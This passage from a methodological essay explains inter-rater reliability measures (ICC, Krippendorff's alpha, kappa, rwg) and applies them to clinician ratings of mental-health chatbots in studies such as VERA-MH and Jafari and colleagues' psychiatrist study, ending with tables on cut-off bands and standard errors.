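- the variance of leniency (0.5 or 1)
- the variance of the remainder (1 or 2)

The variance between subjects was always 2. There were 48 conditions with 1,000 data sets each, and between 0% and 80% of the possible ratings were missing.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random-effects model | Accurate in every condition, finished in seconds |
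| Bayesian hierarchical model | Agreement ICC too low with 30 subjects, took about a minute |
| Maximum likelihood, common-factor model | Consistency ICC too high with 80% missing, sometimes took hours |
| Traditional analysis of variance | Agreement ICC accurate, consistency ICC too low |

The random-effects model is essentially the mixed-effects model that corrects for leniency. Maximum likelihood finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable, using only the ratings that exist. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend this method with Monte Carlo confidence intervals. To compute an interval, a program draws many plausible sets of variance components, calculates the ICC for each set and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the ICCs. The method worked equally well when one rater scored every subject and the others took turns as the second rater, which is common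 when a lead researcher reads everything.

The recommendation is well supported for studies like the simulated ones, but many expert-rating studies are different. The simulated scores were continuous and normally distributed, whereas ratings from 1 to 5 are whole numbers that often bunch near the top. Every simulated subject had at least two ratings, and every pool had at least three raters. Even under these conditions, intervals for the agreement ICC missed the true value too often when there were few raters. The empathy study has only two raters, and 200 of its conversations have only one score, so the simulation did not test a design like it. For that study, it is safest to estimate the variance components from the 50 shared conversations and then calculate the ICC that matches how the researchers will use the scores.

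### The effect of the spread of conversations

The ICC is a share of the total variance, so, like kappa, it can change when the conversations change, even if the raters' scores stay just as close. Suppose the chatbots improve until nearly all of them show similar empathy, and the variance between conversations falls from 0.44 to 0.10. If the leniency and remainder variances stayed the same, A and B would differ by as much as before, but the ICC would be 0.28. If all the conversations were equally good, the ICC would be zero, however close the two scores were.

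Researchers can also raise the ICC by adding very bad conversations. Jha and colleagues' study of motivational interviewing had high ICCs partly for this reason. Of the 100 transcripts that both coders scored, 85 were drawn at random from those written for the study's main comparison. The other 15 came from a model the researchers had told to lecture and confront the client, so that the coders would see examples of bad practice.

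| What the coders scored | ICC | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 0.99 | 61% |
| Number of confrontations | 0.99 | 91% |
| Empathy, 1 to 5 | 0.90 | 71% |
| Softening the client's arguments against change, 1 to 5 | 0.86 | 66% |
| Number of times the therapist gave information | 0.55 | 86% |
| Number of times the therapist sought collaboration | 0.42 | 77% |

The four overall scores from 1 to 5 had ICCs between 0.86 and 0.90, although the coders gave the same score only 66% to 71% of the time. That is slightly more often than A and B, who agreed 60% of the time and have an ICC of 0.63. The coders counted the same number of questions in only 61% of transcripts, yet this count has one of the highest ICCs, because the number of questions varied so much between transcripts that a difference of one or two between coders hardly mattered. The coders matched more often on giving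 information, but it was rare and varied little between transcripts, which tends to lower an ICC.

By a rough calculation, the 15 bad transcripts may have raised the ICC considerably. If the coders matched on 67% of transcripts and otherwise differed by one point, leniency and remainder together have a variance of about 0.17. An ICC of 0.865 then implies a variance between transcripts of about 1.06, more than twice the figure in the empathy study. If the 15 scored 2.5 points below the rest on average, that gap would account for 0.80 of the 1.06, and the ICC among the other 85 transcripts would be about 0.61.

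It was reasonable to include bad transcripts, because coders need to be able to recognise bad counselling. But the ICC applies to a mixture of good and bad transcripts, and the researchers then compared ten models whose count of such behaviours was zero. Telling good transcripts from slightly better ones is harder, so reliability was probably lower for those comparisons. Jha and colleagues also don't say whether their figures are for one coder or the average of two. If they are for the average, the single-coder ICCs for the overall scores are only 0.76 to 0.81.

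### Within-group agreement

The within-group agreement index, $r_{wg}$, measures how close the scores are without requiring the conversations to differ. For one conversation it is

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2_E}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the raters' scores for that conversation and $\sigma^2_E$ is the variance expected if they didn't agree at all. Researchers usually assume that raters without any agreement would scatter their scores evenly over the scale. As O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, explains, the expected variance for a scale with $K$ points is then $(K^2-1)/12$, or 2 for five points. If five experts give a conversation 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, the variance is 0.7 and the index is 0.65. In the empathy study the average index is 0.87, and it would stay at 0.87 if all the conversations were equally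 good and the ICC fell to zero.

The evenly scattered baseline overstates agreement when experts tend to be lenient, rarely using the bottom of the scale, or to stay near the middle, because it counts the shared habit as agreement. Meyer, Mumford and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg*, found that organisational researchers have largely relied on it anyway. They note a conflict of interest, since the people who choose the baseline usually hope to find agreement.

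#### Repairing a strained therapy session

Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the index with this baseline in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*. They built a system that simulates therapy sessions in which the counsellor upsets the client, for example by pressing for details, and then has to notice, repair the relationship and change the plan. Twenty licensed therapists judged 20 randomly chosen episodes of this kind, divided into four sets of five, with five therapists rating each set. The therapists answered five questions on scales from 1 to 5, and the average scores were between 3.52 and 3.72.

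The index, $r_{wg}$, was between 0.54 and 0.67 on the five questions. But only 10% of the ratings were 1 or 2, compared with 40% if the scores were spread evenly. The variance of the therapists' scores within an episode is $2 \times (1 - r_{wg})$. The table compares this variance with the variance of all the ratings, calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Question | $r_{wg}$ | Variance within an episode | Variance of all ratings |
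|---|---|---|---|
| Is the client's upset reaction plausible? | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Is the repair plan appropriate? | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Does the counsellor respond appropriately? | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Does the client respond plausibly to the repair? | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Is the decision about the therapy plan appropriate? | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Therapists who rated the same episode differed at least as much as therapists who rated different episodes. If the baseline were the observed spread of ratings, the index would be zero or slightly negative on every question, and an ICC would be close to zero. A less extreme baseline, in which raters without agreement favour the middle of the scale, has a variance of 1.33 and gives index values of about 0.3 to 0.5.

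The spread of the actual ratings is a harsh baseline. Meyer and colleagues argue that the baseline should reflect the raters' biases, not the quality of what they rated. If all 20 episodes were fairly plausible, the therapists were right to avoid the bottom of the scale, and avoiding it together is a kind of agreement. We can't tell from the ratings whether this or a general reluctance to give low scores explains the pattern. The ratings support the conclusion that therapists found the episodes moderately plausible on the whole, but they contain almost no information about which episodes were better.

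Combining questions can raise the index without any change in the ratings. Chai and colleagues report 0.75 for the two questions about how the repair went combined, but 0.60 and 0.67 for the questions separately. The formula for several questions works like the Spearman–Brown formula, so the index rises with the number of questions. O'Neill shows that the same spread of scores gives 0.40 with two questions and 0.77 with ten. The average deviation, which Chai and colleagues also report, needs no baseline and is easier to interpret. On average, a therapist's score was 0.60 to 0.71 points away from the group's average for the episode.

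The researchers also built a version of the system whose counsellor never repairs the relationship. An automated rater scored its sessions at 4.22 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 4.84 for the full system. Including some of these sessions in the therapists' sets would have made the test more informative, because an ICC could then have shown whether the therapists noticed the difference.

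## Why clinicians agree in one study and not in another

Two studies published in 2026 had mental-health professionals judge how chatbots respond to people in distress, and the raters agreed far more in one than in the other. In the VERA-MH validation, the clinicians' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbot replies on eight qualities, and the alphas ranged from −0.20 to 0.21. The experts in both studies were qualified and experienced, used a written rubric and did not know which chatbot they were reading. The difference must therefore come from the task, the choice of raters, their training or the calculation.

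### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages of the kind a distressed person might send to a chatbot. The messages covered ten risks, such as a reply that supports suicidal thoughts or goes along with a delusion, at three levels of severity and three of directness. In a direct message, for example, a drinker says he is drinking far more than before, while in a less direct one he only hints that his evenings have become more elaborate. They sent every message to GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, which gave 360 single replies.

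The three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, discussing the anchors and practising on other replies. Each then rated all 360 replies alone. The best score on every factor is 5, so a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm. The table gives each psychiatrist's average, the single-rater ICC and alpha.

| Factor | A | B | C | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
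| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

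Less than 9% of the variation in scores for boundaries came from differences between the replies. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICCs only to between 0.22 and 0.56. Across all the factors, two psychiatrists gave the same score in about 34% of comparisons, not far above the 20% that random choices on a five-point scale would give.

Of the ten risks in the study by Jafari and colleagues, the psychiatrists disagreed most about psychosis and suicide. The average distance of the three scores from their mean was 0.602 for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest of the ten. Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox, since the rules on suicide are clearer than the rules on ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real (95% interval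 0.02 to 0.26) but small. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 have an average distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have one of 0.67, so the averages for all ten risks fall between those two values. If the replies about ADHD were also more uniformly good, the psychiatrists had less room to disagree about them.

### What a negative alpha means

Alpha is negative when raters disagree more than randomly paired scores would, which can happen even if they don't rank the replies in opposite orders. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 on boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low, which seems to imply opposite rankings.

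Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. They disagree about every reply, but two scores drawn at random from all their scores differ only half the time. Observed disagreement is therefore twice the expected amount, and alpha is 1 − 2, or −1, even though neither rater ranked any reply above another. If there are three raters, and each gives every reply the same score but a different score from the other two raters, two random scores differ two thirds of the time, and alpha is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5.

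In the boundaries scores, psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), while A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. Jafari and colleagues cite as evidence of systematic divergence that C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A rated 4 (96%). But C also gave a 2 to 169 of the other 190 (89%), so C's score was nearly always the same, whatever A's rating.

A rough calculation from the published averages supports this. If each psychiatrist had assigned boundaries scores at their usual rates without reading the replies, alpha would have been between about −0.15 and −0.3, depending on how the coefficient weights the distance between scores and how widely B's scores were spread. The observed value is inside that range, so a steady difference in standards is enough to explain it.

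The ICC of 0.087 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.123) is also evidence that the psychiatrists did not mostly rank the replies in opposite orders, which would have made it negative. On average they agreed slightly about which replies were better, though one of the three pairs could still have disagreed about the order.

Differences in leniency don't explain the rest of the table. On active listening, the three psychiatrists mostly disagreed about particular replies. The ICC was only 0.295 even though their average ratings were within 0.40 points of one another. Subtracting each psychiatrist's average from their ratings would therefore change little.

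### Three clinical philosophies

After the rating, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A, a child and adolescent specialist, first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that could not. B, who treats adults, cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, because a safe but cold reply may make a person close the chat for good. C stressed culture and context. Because a chatbot can't determine how isolated its users are or whom they might consult, C thought it should always tell them that it is an AI and not a professional.

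The boundaries scores follow directly from these views. C reported giving a high score only when the reply included such a reminder, and was surprised at how few did. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to provide therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreement is principled, that both positions are defensible in psychiatric practice, and that neither averaging nor calibration would remove it.

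The interviews are good evidence of a real difference of opinion about disclaimers, but weaker evidence that philosophy explains the other seven factors. The psychiatrists gave their reasons after scoring, and the researchers analysed the interviews to explain the scores. Only one psychiatrist held each philosophy, so the study can't separate the effect of a cultural orientation from C's personal scoring habits. Jafari and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell how consistent any of the psychiatrists was, because each rated each reply only once. If C would have given different empathy scores a month later, some of the disagreement is ordinary error.

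The interpretation of C's ratings also depends on the direction of the harm scales, which Jafari and colleagues describe in two opposite ways. In their rubric, a 1 for severity means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. When they discuss C, however, they treat higher scores as more harm and conclude that C found the replies both more dangerous and less adequate than the others did. The psychiatrists must have used the rubric's direction, because their average harm scores were between 3.9 and 4.8, and on the reversed reading all three would have expected serious harm from nearly every reply.

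C therefore saw the least danger in the replies but gave them the lowest scores for empathy and boundaries. Those ratings are coherent, but they don't reflect the uniformly strict outlook that Jafari and colleagues describe. The other raters' scores also match their philosophies only loosely. B, who emphasised engagement, saw the most potential harm, and A, the safety-first psychiatrist, was in the middle.

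The psychiatrists may not have distinguished between the eight factors. Severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, so the two scales were nearly redundant. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901, compared with 0.397 for A and 0.051 for C. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that the psychiatrists scored from an overall impression and that each had a different idea of how the factors relate. C's correlation is low partly because C gave almost every reply the same boundaries score.

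### VERA-MH before and after

Clinicians agreed about as poorly in Spring Health's first attempt at VERA-MH, a 2025 pilot, as they did in the Stanford study. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time. Belli and colleagues found the most agreement on whether the chatbot had detected a risk of suicide (48%) and the least on whether it had then taken appropriate action (36%).

The pilot paper doesn't report a chance-corrected coefficient such as alpha, but its figures allow an estimate. The clinicians chose "Best Practice" in 46% of their ratings and "Actively Damaging" in 7%, and most of the rest fell into one merged middle category. Chance alone would produce agreement of roughly 37% to 44%. The clinicians agreed 43% of the time, so alpha was probably no higher than 0.1. Belli and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the limited training they gave the clinicians and to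 response options that were hard to tell apart.

In the validation study by Bentley and colleagues, the raters were two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists, with 8 to 21 years of experience. After training and calibration, one psychologist and two of the other clinicians read each conversation. They filled in a 30-item form instead of choosing a score from an overall impression. Each item was tied to one criterion, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question about safety. In each dimension, the most serious item that applied determined the category, so meeting a single criterion for "High Potential for Harm" was enough to put the chatbot in that category. After each block of 30 conversations, the researchers calculated agreement and gave the clinicians general feedback.

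Alpha across all five dimensions was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82), and pairs of clinicians differed in only 17% of comparisons.

When the clinicians disagreed, their ratings were often at opposite ends of the scale. The most common mismatch was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", with 63 of the 229 cases, compared with 51 between "Best Practice" and "Suboptimal". Clinicians who score on a five-point scale usually differ by one point, but on the VERA-MH form, overlooking a helpline number can move a clinician's rating from one end to the other. Bentley and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

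The pattern of dissent suggests that many of these disagreements were slips. In the 113 judgements that split two to one, the psychologist was the dissenter only seven times, compared with about 38 if all three raters had been equally likely to dissent. A difference in outlook between psychologists and counsellors would have set the psychologist against the other two more often.

The authors and raters all work for the company that built the test, and the authors hold equity in it. They acknowledge that shared procedures and risk guidelines may have inflated agreement, and they want outside clinicians to repeat the exercise.

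### Agreement within TherapyGym

Agreement can vary almost as much within one study. Two practitioners with formal training in the therapy, both coauthors of the paper, scored therapy sessions for Huang and colleagues. They watched the Beck Institute's training videos together, discussed the reasons for the anchors, and then independently scored the same set of about 23 of the 116 sessions. The table shows their agreement on each skill.

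| Skill | Alpha | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Homework | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Feedback | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Collaboration | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Strategy for change | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Agenda | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Understanding | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Focus | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Use of techniques | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Guided discovery | 0.23 | 0.54 |

Alpha was three times as high for pacing as for guided discovery, although the same two practitioners rated both after the same training. The rank correlation, which ignores differences in leniency, was 0.54 for guided discovery, so they ranked the sessions in a moderately similar order but probably used different parts of the scale. For the use of techniques, alpha and the rank correlation were both 0.35, so the practitioners disagreed about which sessions were better.

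These comparisons are imprecise because they come from about 23 sessions. The 95% interval is 0.23 ± 0.45 for guided discovery and ± 0.21 for pacing, so the intervals overlap. Huang and colleagues dropped guided discovery and the use of techniques from the score they used to train their chatbot, which made the training signal more reliable but left out two central skills of the therapy.

### Weighing the explanations

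The four sets of ratings differ in nearly every respect.

| | What the experts rated | Scale | Preparation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 single replies | Eight scores from 1 to 5 | 90 minutes together | Alpha −0.20 to 0.21 |
| Belli and colleagues, pilot | Conversations | Five dimensions, five options | Limited | 43% exact |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 conversations | Five dimensions, four categories from 30 items | Training, calibration, feedback | Alpha 0.77 |
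| Huang and colleagues | About 23 ten-turn sessions | 11 scores from 0 to 6 | Videos, discussion of anchors | Alpha 0.23 to 0.72 |

**Single replies or whole conversations.** Psychiatrists reading one reply have to guess who sent the message. B told the interviewers that the same reply might suit one patient and harm another, and that two raters may imagine different patients. A whole conversation tells raters more about the patient. But the VERA-MH pilot also used whole conversations, and its clinicians hardly agreed, so whole conversations aren't enough on their own to produce agreement.

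Studies of single replies can also report high agreement. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (Rahman, Badawi and colleagues, 2026) reports 96% agreement among three licensed clinicians who rated replies to 267 people on seven qualities. That figure counts each score only as adequate or inadequate. The replies averaged 4.69 out of 5 after the researchers' system revised them, so nearly every score must have been adequate. Two clinicians who each called a random 98% of replies adequate, without reading them, would also agree 96% of the time.

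Clinicians may agree more when they rate something observable in the transcript than when they give a global score. More than half of the ratings on VERA-MH's "confirms risk" dimension were "High Potential for Harm", in all but one case because the chatbot had never established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Two clinicians can settle that by looking for the question in the transcript. They have no such check on whether a reply conveys deep understanding, which the Stanford rubric requires for a 5 on empathy. The TherapyGym figures fit this idea only partly. Homework is easy to spot and had a high alpha, and interpersonal effectiveness is a matter of impression and had a low one. But agenda setting is also easy to spot and had an alpha of 0.46, while pacing calls for judgement and had the highest alpha.

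On the boundaries factor, a global score can turn a small difference in interpretation into a large difference in rating. The anchor for 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. The anchor for 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a therapist, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI meets half of each description. When scoring such replies, C focused on the missing disclaimer and A on the recommendation. VERA-MH settles this question in its rubric, which classes failing to disclose AI status as "Suboptimal". Clinicians who follow that rule will agree even if they have different views on disclaimers.

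Belli and colleagues stress better training as the reason for their higher agreement, which is plausible. Feedback during the study probably mattered less, because alpha was already 0.81 on the first 30 conversations, before the clinicians had received any, and was 0.77 across all 90. The feedback may have prevented drift, but no group went without it, so nobody can tell. Training alone can't account for the difference, since the Stanford psychiatrists and the TherapyGym practitioners also prepared together.

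Part of the difference may come from how much the conversations varied in quality. The VERA-MH conversations included users with no suicide risk and users in immediate danger, and the clinicians spread their ratings fairly evenly over the categories. Most of the Stanford averages were near 4, and ICC and alpha tend to be lower when the rated items differ less. This can't be the whole explanation, because raw agreement also differed. Pairs of VERA-MH clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time, compared with 34% for the Stanford psychiatrists, who had only one more option to choose from.

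The 0.77 is calculated across all five VERA-MH dimensions together, which inflates alpha when the dimensions have different typical ratings. The share rated "High Potential for Harm" was 54% for confirming risk and 50% for guiding the user to human care, but about 1% for detecting risk and for supportive conversation, and 14% for keeping to the limits of an AI. If two clinicians assigned harm ratings at random within each dimension at these rates, their alpha for harmful or not would be zero in every dimension but about 0.30 across all five, because both would give more harm ratings in the same dimensions. The Stanford figures show a similar effect, with eight alphas that average 0.03 but a pooled alpha of 0.15.

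Pooling therefore accounts for some of the 0.77, but probably well under half. Bentley and colleagues checked another possible source of inflation. A clinician who finds no risk in a conversation automatically marks the other four dimensions "Not Relevant", so one agreement can be counted as five. Removing those ratings made little difference.

**Choice of raters.** Jafari and colleagues picked three psychiatrists who differed in specialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treat, while Bentley and colleagues drew their raters from one company's team leads and psychologists. These choices made disagreement more likely in the first study and agreement more likely in the second. Jafari and colleagues present their study as an existence proof because three psychiatrists can show that strong disagreement happens but not how common it is.

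In both studies, agreement also depended on the chatbot. The psychiatrists in the Stanford study disagreed more about GPT-5's boundaries than about any other model's. VERA-MH's clinicians were most consistent on GPT-4o, and during practice they had been less consistent on chatbots with longer, more complicated replies. The subsets were small, but an agreement figure from one chatbot may not hold for another.

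The comparison between the VERA-MH pilot and the validation is the most informative, because the subject was the same and alpha rose from about zero to 0.77. Clinicians can therefore agree about how a chatbot should handle suicide risk. But the rubric, form, training, raters and conversations all changed at once, so the comparison can't show which change raised alpha. The most likely cause seems to be the combination of observable items and training that taught raters to interpret them the same way. A direct test would be to give the VERA-MH form to psychiatrists as varied as the Stanford three.

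### Settling disagreement or preserving it

Researchers who regard disagreement as error will want to rewrite the rubric wherever raters disagree, retrain the raters and have them discuss the remaining cases until they agree on one score. The VERA-MH results support this approach, as does the rise in agreement when Chen and colleagues required raters to quote their evidence for goal persistence.

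*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental-health interventions that language models recommend, also reports that agreement rose after a change to the coding rules, but the new rules may not be the main reason. Two coders marked whether each reply recommended an intervention, advised against it, was neutral or was mixed. Nearly all their disagreements in the first round were between "neutral" and "recommended", so the researchers amended the rules for that boundary. In the second round, alpha rose from 0.574 to 0.614 on the four-way choice, and from 0.771 to 0.837 on whether the reply advised against the intervention. The latter question counts "neutral" and "recommended" as the same answer, so the new rules can hardly have caused this larger gain. The second round used different replies, which may have been easier, and the coders had more practice.

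Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration or adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. Long discussion might make raters conform to the group, and their scores would then no longer represent three independent professional opinions. Adjudication also assumes that there is a right answer to find, and as B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." To agree on boundaries, A or C would have to give up a considered view. VERA-MH's clinicians avoided this only because the choice was already built into their rubric, which the 0.77 doesn't show.

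They propose that experts state their clinical framework before they start, and that researchers publish the ratings by framework instead of as a single average. Where experts agree well on a dimension, averaging is fine. Where they don't, the disagreement would be a signal to make the chatbot more cautious or to involve a human. An average can misrepresent both raters in these cases. If A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, and the anchor for 3 describes a partial disclaimer, which neither psychiatrist thinks the reply has.

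This proposal has its own problems. With one psychiatrist per framework, researchers would be reporting the personal habits of A, B and C as the views of clinical schools. They would need several raters per framework to find out whether it predicts scores. Treating every disagreement as a legitimate view also lets mistakes stand, such as a rater missing a helpline number. And a company still has to choose one framework or combine several to decide whether to release a chatbot. Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose outlook suits the setting, such as a crisis line, but concede that this fails for general-purpose chatbots, whose next user may be idly curious or in danger.

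The two approaches suit different parts of the same rating. If A and C disagree about whether a reply says that it comes from an AI, one of them has misread it. If they disagree about how much a missing disclaimer should lower the score, they differ in values, and discussion may not bring them closer. If the rubric had a separate item for each question, researchers could correct the first kind of disagreement and report the second. For factors that are harder to split this way, it would help to have the psychiatrists score some replies again after a few weeks, because a settled clinical view should produce the same score twice.

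## How much agreement is enough

Researchers usually judge whether agreement is high enough by looking up their coefficient in a published list of cut-offs. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) introduced the best-known list while reanalysing an older study of multiple sclerosis. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had read the same patients' records and sorted the patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful. They chose the same class for 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients (43%) and 33 of the 69 New Orleans patients (48%). Cohen's kappa is 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients, both "fair" on the list. Landis and Koch wrote that their divisions were "clearly arbitrary" but useful for discussing that one example.

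### One value, several labels

Others have used different bands. The statistician Douglas Altman merged the two lowest bands in 1991 and renamed some of the others. The psychologist Domenic Cicchetti published four bands for clinical instruments in 1994. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, proposed stricter bands for the ICC. They also warned that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist, because a low ICC may only mean that the rated items were similar or that there were few raters.

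Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha come from content analysis, in which people code newspapers and broadcasts. He observed in a 1980 textbook that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. In the 2004 edition, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, he wrote that it is customary to require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit, for tentative conclusions only.

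The last column of the table shows how each list would label the invented empathy study, which has a single-rater ICC of 0.63. Its alpha and quadratic-weighted kappa are both 0.62, so each list gives the same label for any of the three statistics.

| List | Bands | Empathy study |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Below 0 poor, 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect | Substantial |
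| Altman | Up to 0.20 poor, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 good, above 0.80 very good | Good |
| Cicchetti | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent | Good |
| Koo and Li | Below 0.50 poor, 0.50–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent | Moderate |
| Krippendorff | Below 0.667 too low, 0.667–0.80 tentative conclusions, 0.80 and above reliable | Too low |

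The choice of coefficient can change the label as much as the choice of list. On Landis and Koch's list, agreement on the same 50 pairs of empathy scores is "fair" by unweighted kappa (0.40), "moderate" by linear-weighted kappa (0.51), "substantial" by quadratic-weighted kappa (0.62) and "almost perfect" by AC2 (0.91). Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, recommend weighted coefficients for many tasks but concede that weighting makes the values even harder to interpret.

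*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five observers rated 40 newspaper articles from 0 to 3 for how likely a political challenger seemed to win. Alpha was 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally and 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the scores into account, because most disagreements were by only one step. Hayes and Krippendorff describe 0.76 as a modest degree of reliability, while it falls under "substantial" on Landis and Koch's list.

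Hayes and Krippendorff also calculate the probability that the true reliability is below a chosen minimum. A computer program redraws the paired ratings at random 10,000 times, recalculates alpha each time and counts how often it is below the minimum. For the newspaper articles, the probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. The reliability of the empathy study's ratings is much less certain. Their consistency ICC was 0.65, and a rough calculation gives a probability of about 57% that the true value is below 0.667. Koo and Li recommend applying the labels to the whole 95% interval, which here runs from 0.46 to 0.79, or from "poor" to "good".

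Researchers who choose their own minimum for agreement can pick one that their study meets. For VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues used an alpha of 0.70 as the threshold for reliable agreement, and their clinicians reached 0.77. By Krippendorff's customary threshold of 0.80, that result would support only tentative conclusions. Neither threshold was designed for ratings of suicide risk. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a text on a University of York website, makes the more useful point that what counts as good agreement depends on how the ratings will be used.

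### Judging one conversation

Some decisions depend on the score of a single conversation, such as whether to send it to a safety team or use it to train a chatbot. For these decisions, the relevant figure is the reliability for the number of raters who will score each conversation, which is usually one.

In the empathy study, the variance components are 0.44 for the conversations, 0.024 for leniency (the 0.02 given earlier, before rounding) and 0.24 for the remainder. One clinician's score therefore differs from the average that many clinicians would give by a typical amount of

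$$\sqrt{0.024 + 0.24} = 0.51$$

points, so the 95% margin is about one point either way. That is a wide margin when almost all the scores are 3, 4 or 5.

Extreme scores are also likely to be exaggerated. The average score in the study is 4.04. If a clinician gives a conversation a 2, the best estimate of the average score many clinicians would give it is $4.04 - 0.63 \times (4.04 - 2)$, or about 2.8. The low score probably reflects some harshness or a bad moment as well as a weak conversation.

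Suppose the researchers want to review every conversation that scores 3 or lower. Clinician A would send 10 of the 50 shared conversations for review and clinician B would send 14, but only 8 would be on both lists. They agree on 84% of the decisions, yet for half of the 16 conversations that either would send, whether the conversation is reviewed depends on which clinician rated it.

Having B reread only the conversations that A flagged wouldn't solve this, because it would miss the six that only B would flag. A gave four of those a 4 and two a 5. If B reread everything that A scored 4 or lower, B would read 30 of the 50 conversations and find four of the six.

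The other option is to average more clinicians' scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, three clinicians per conversation would bring reliability above 0.80, and six would bring it above 0.90. Collecting that many ratings is realistic for a few dozen disputed conversations but not for thousands. An ICC of 0.63 is therefore too low for decisions about individual conversations if an error could hurt someone, whatever label a list of cutoffs gives it.

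### Comparing chatbots

A company choosing between two chatbots needs their average scores, and much of the error in single scores cancels in an average. Leniency is the exception, because a lenient rater is lenient on every conversation. If $R$ raters divide $n$ conversations equally and each conversation gets one score, the standard error of a chatbot's average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_q + \sigma^2_e}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_l}{R}}$$

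where $\sigma^2_q$, $\sigma^2_e$ and $\sigma^2_l$ are the variances for conversations, remainder and leniency. It measures how far the average is likely to be from the one that many clinicians would give after reading many of the chatbot's conversations. More conversations reduce the first term, but only more raters reduce the second. With one rater and 100 conversations, the terms are 0.68/100 and 0.024, which add up to 0.031, and the square root is 0.18.

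| Raters | Conversations | Conversations per rater | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |

If a single rater reads 1,000 conversations instead of 100, the standard error of the average rating falls only from 0.18 to 0.16. Dividing the original 100 among four raters lowers it from 0.18 to 0.113 with no extra reading. Having all four read all 100 would take four times as much reading and lower the error only to 0.105.

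These errors matter when a chatbot has to meet a fixed standard. If one clinician gives 100 conversations an average of 4.16, the 95% range is roughly 3.8 to 4.5. This result doesn't show whether other clinicians' ratings would average at least 4.

#### What cancels when the same raters score both chatbots

If the same clinicians score both chatbots in equal shares, their leniency cancels. With 100 conversations per chatbot, the standard error of the difference is

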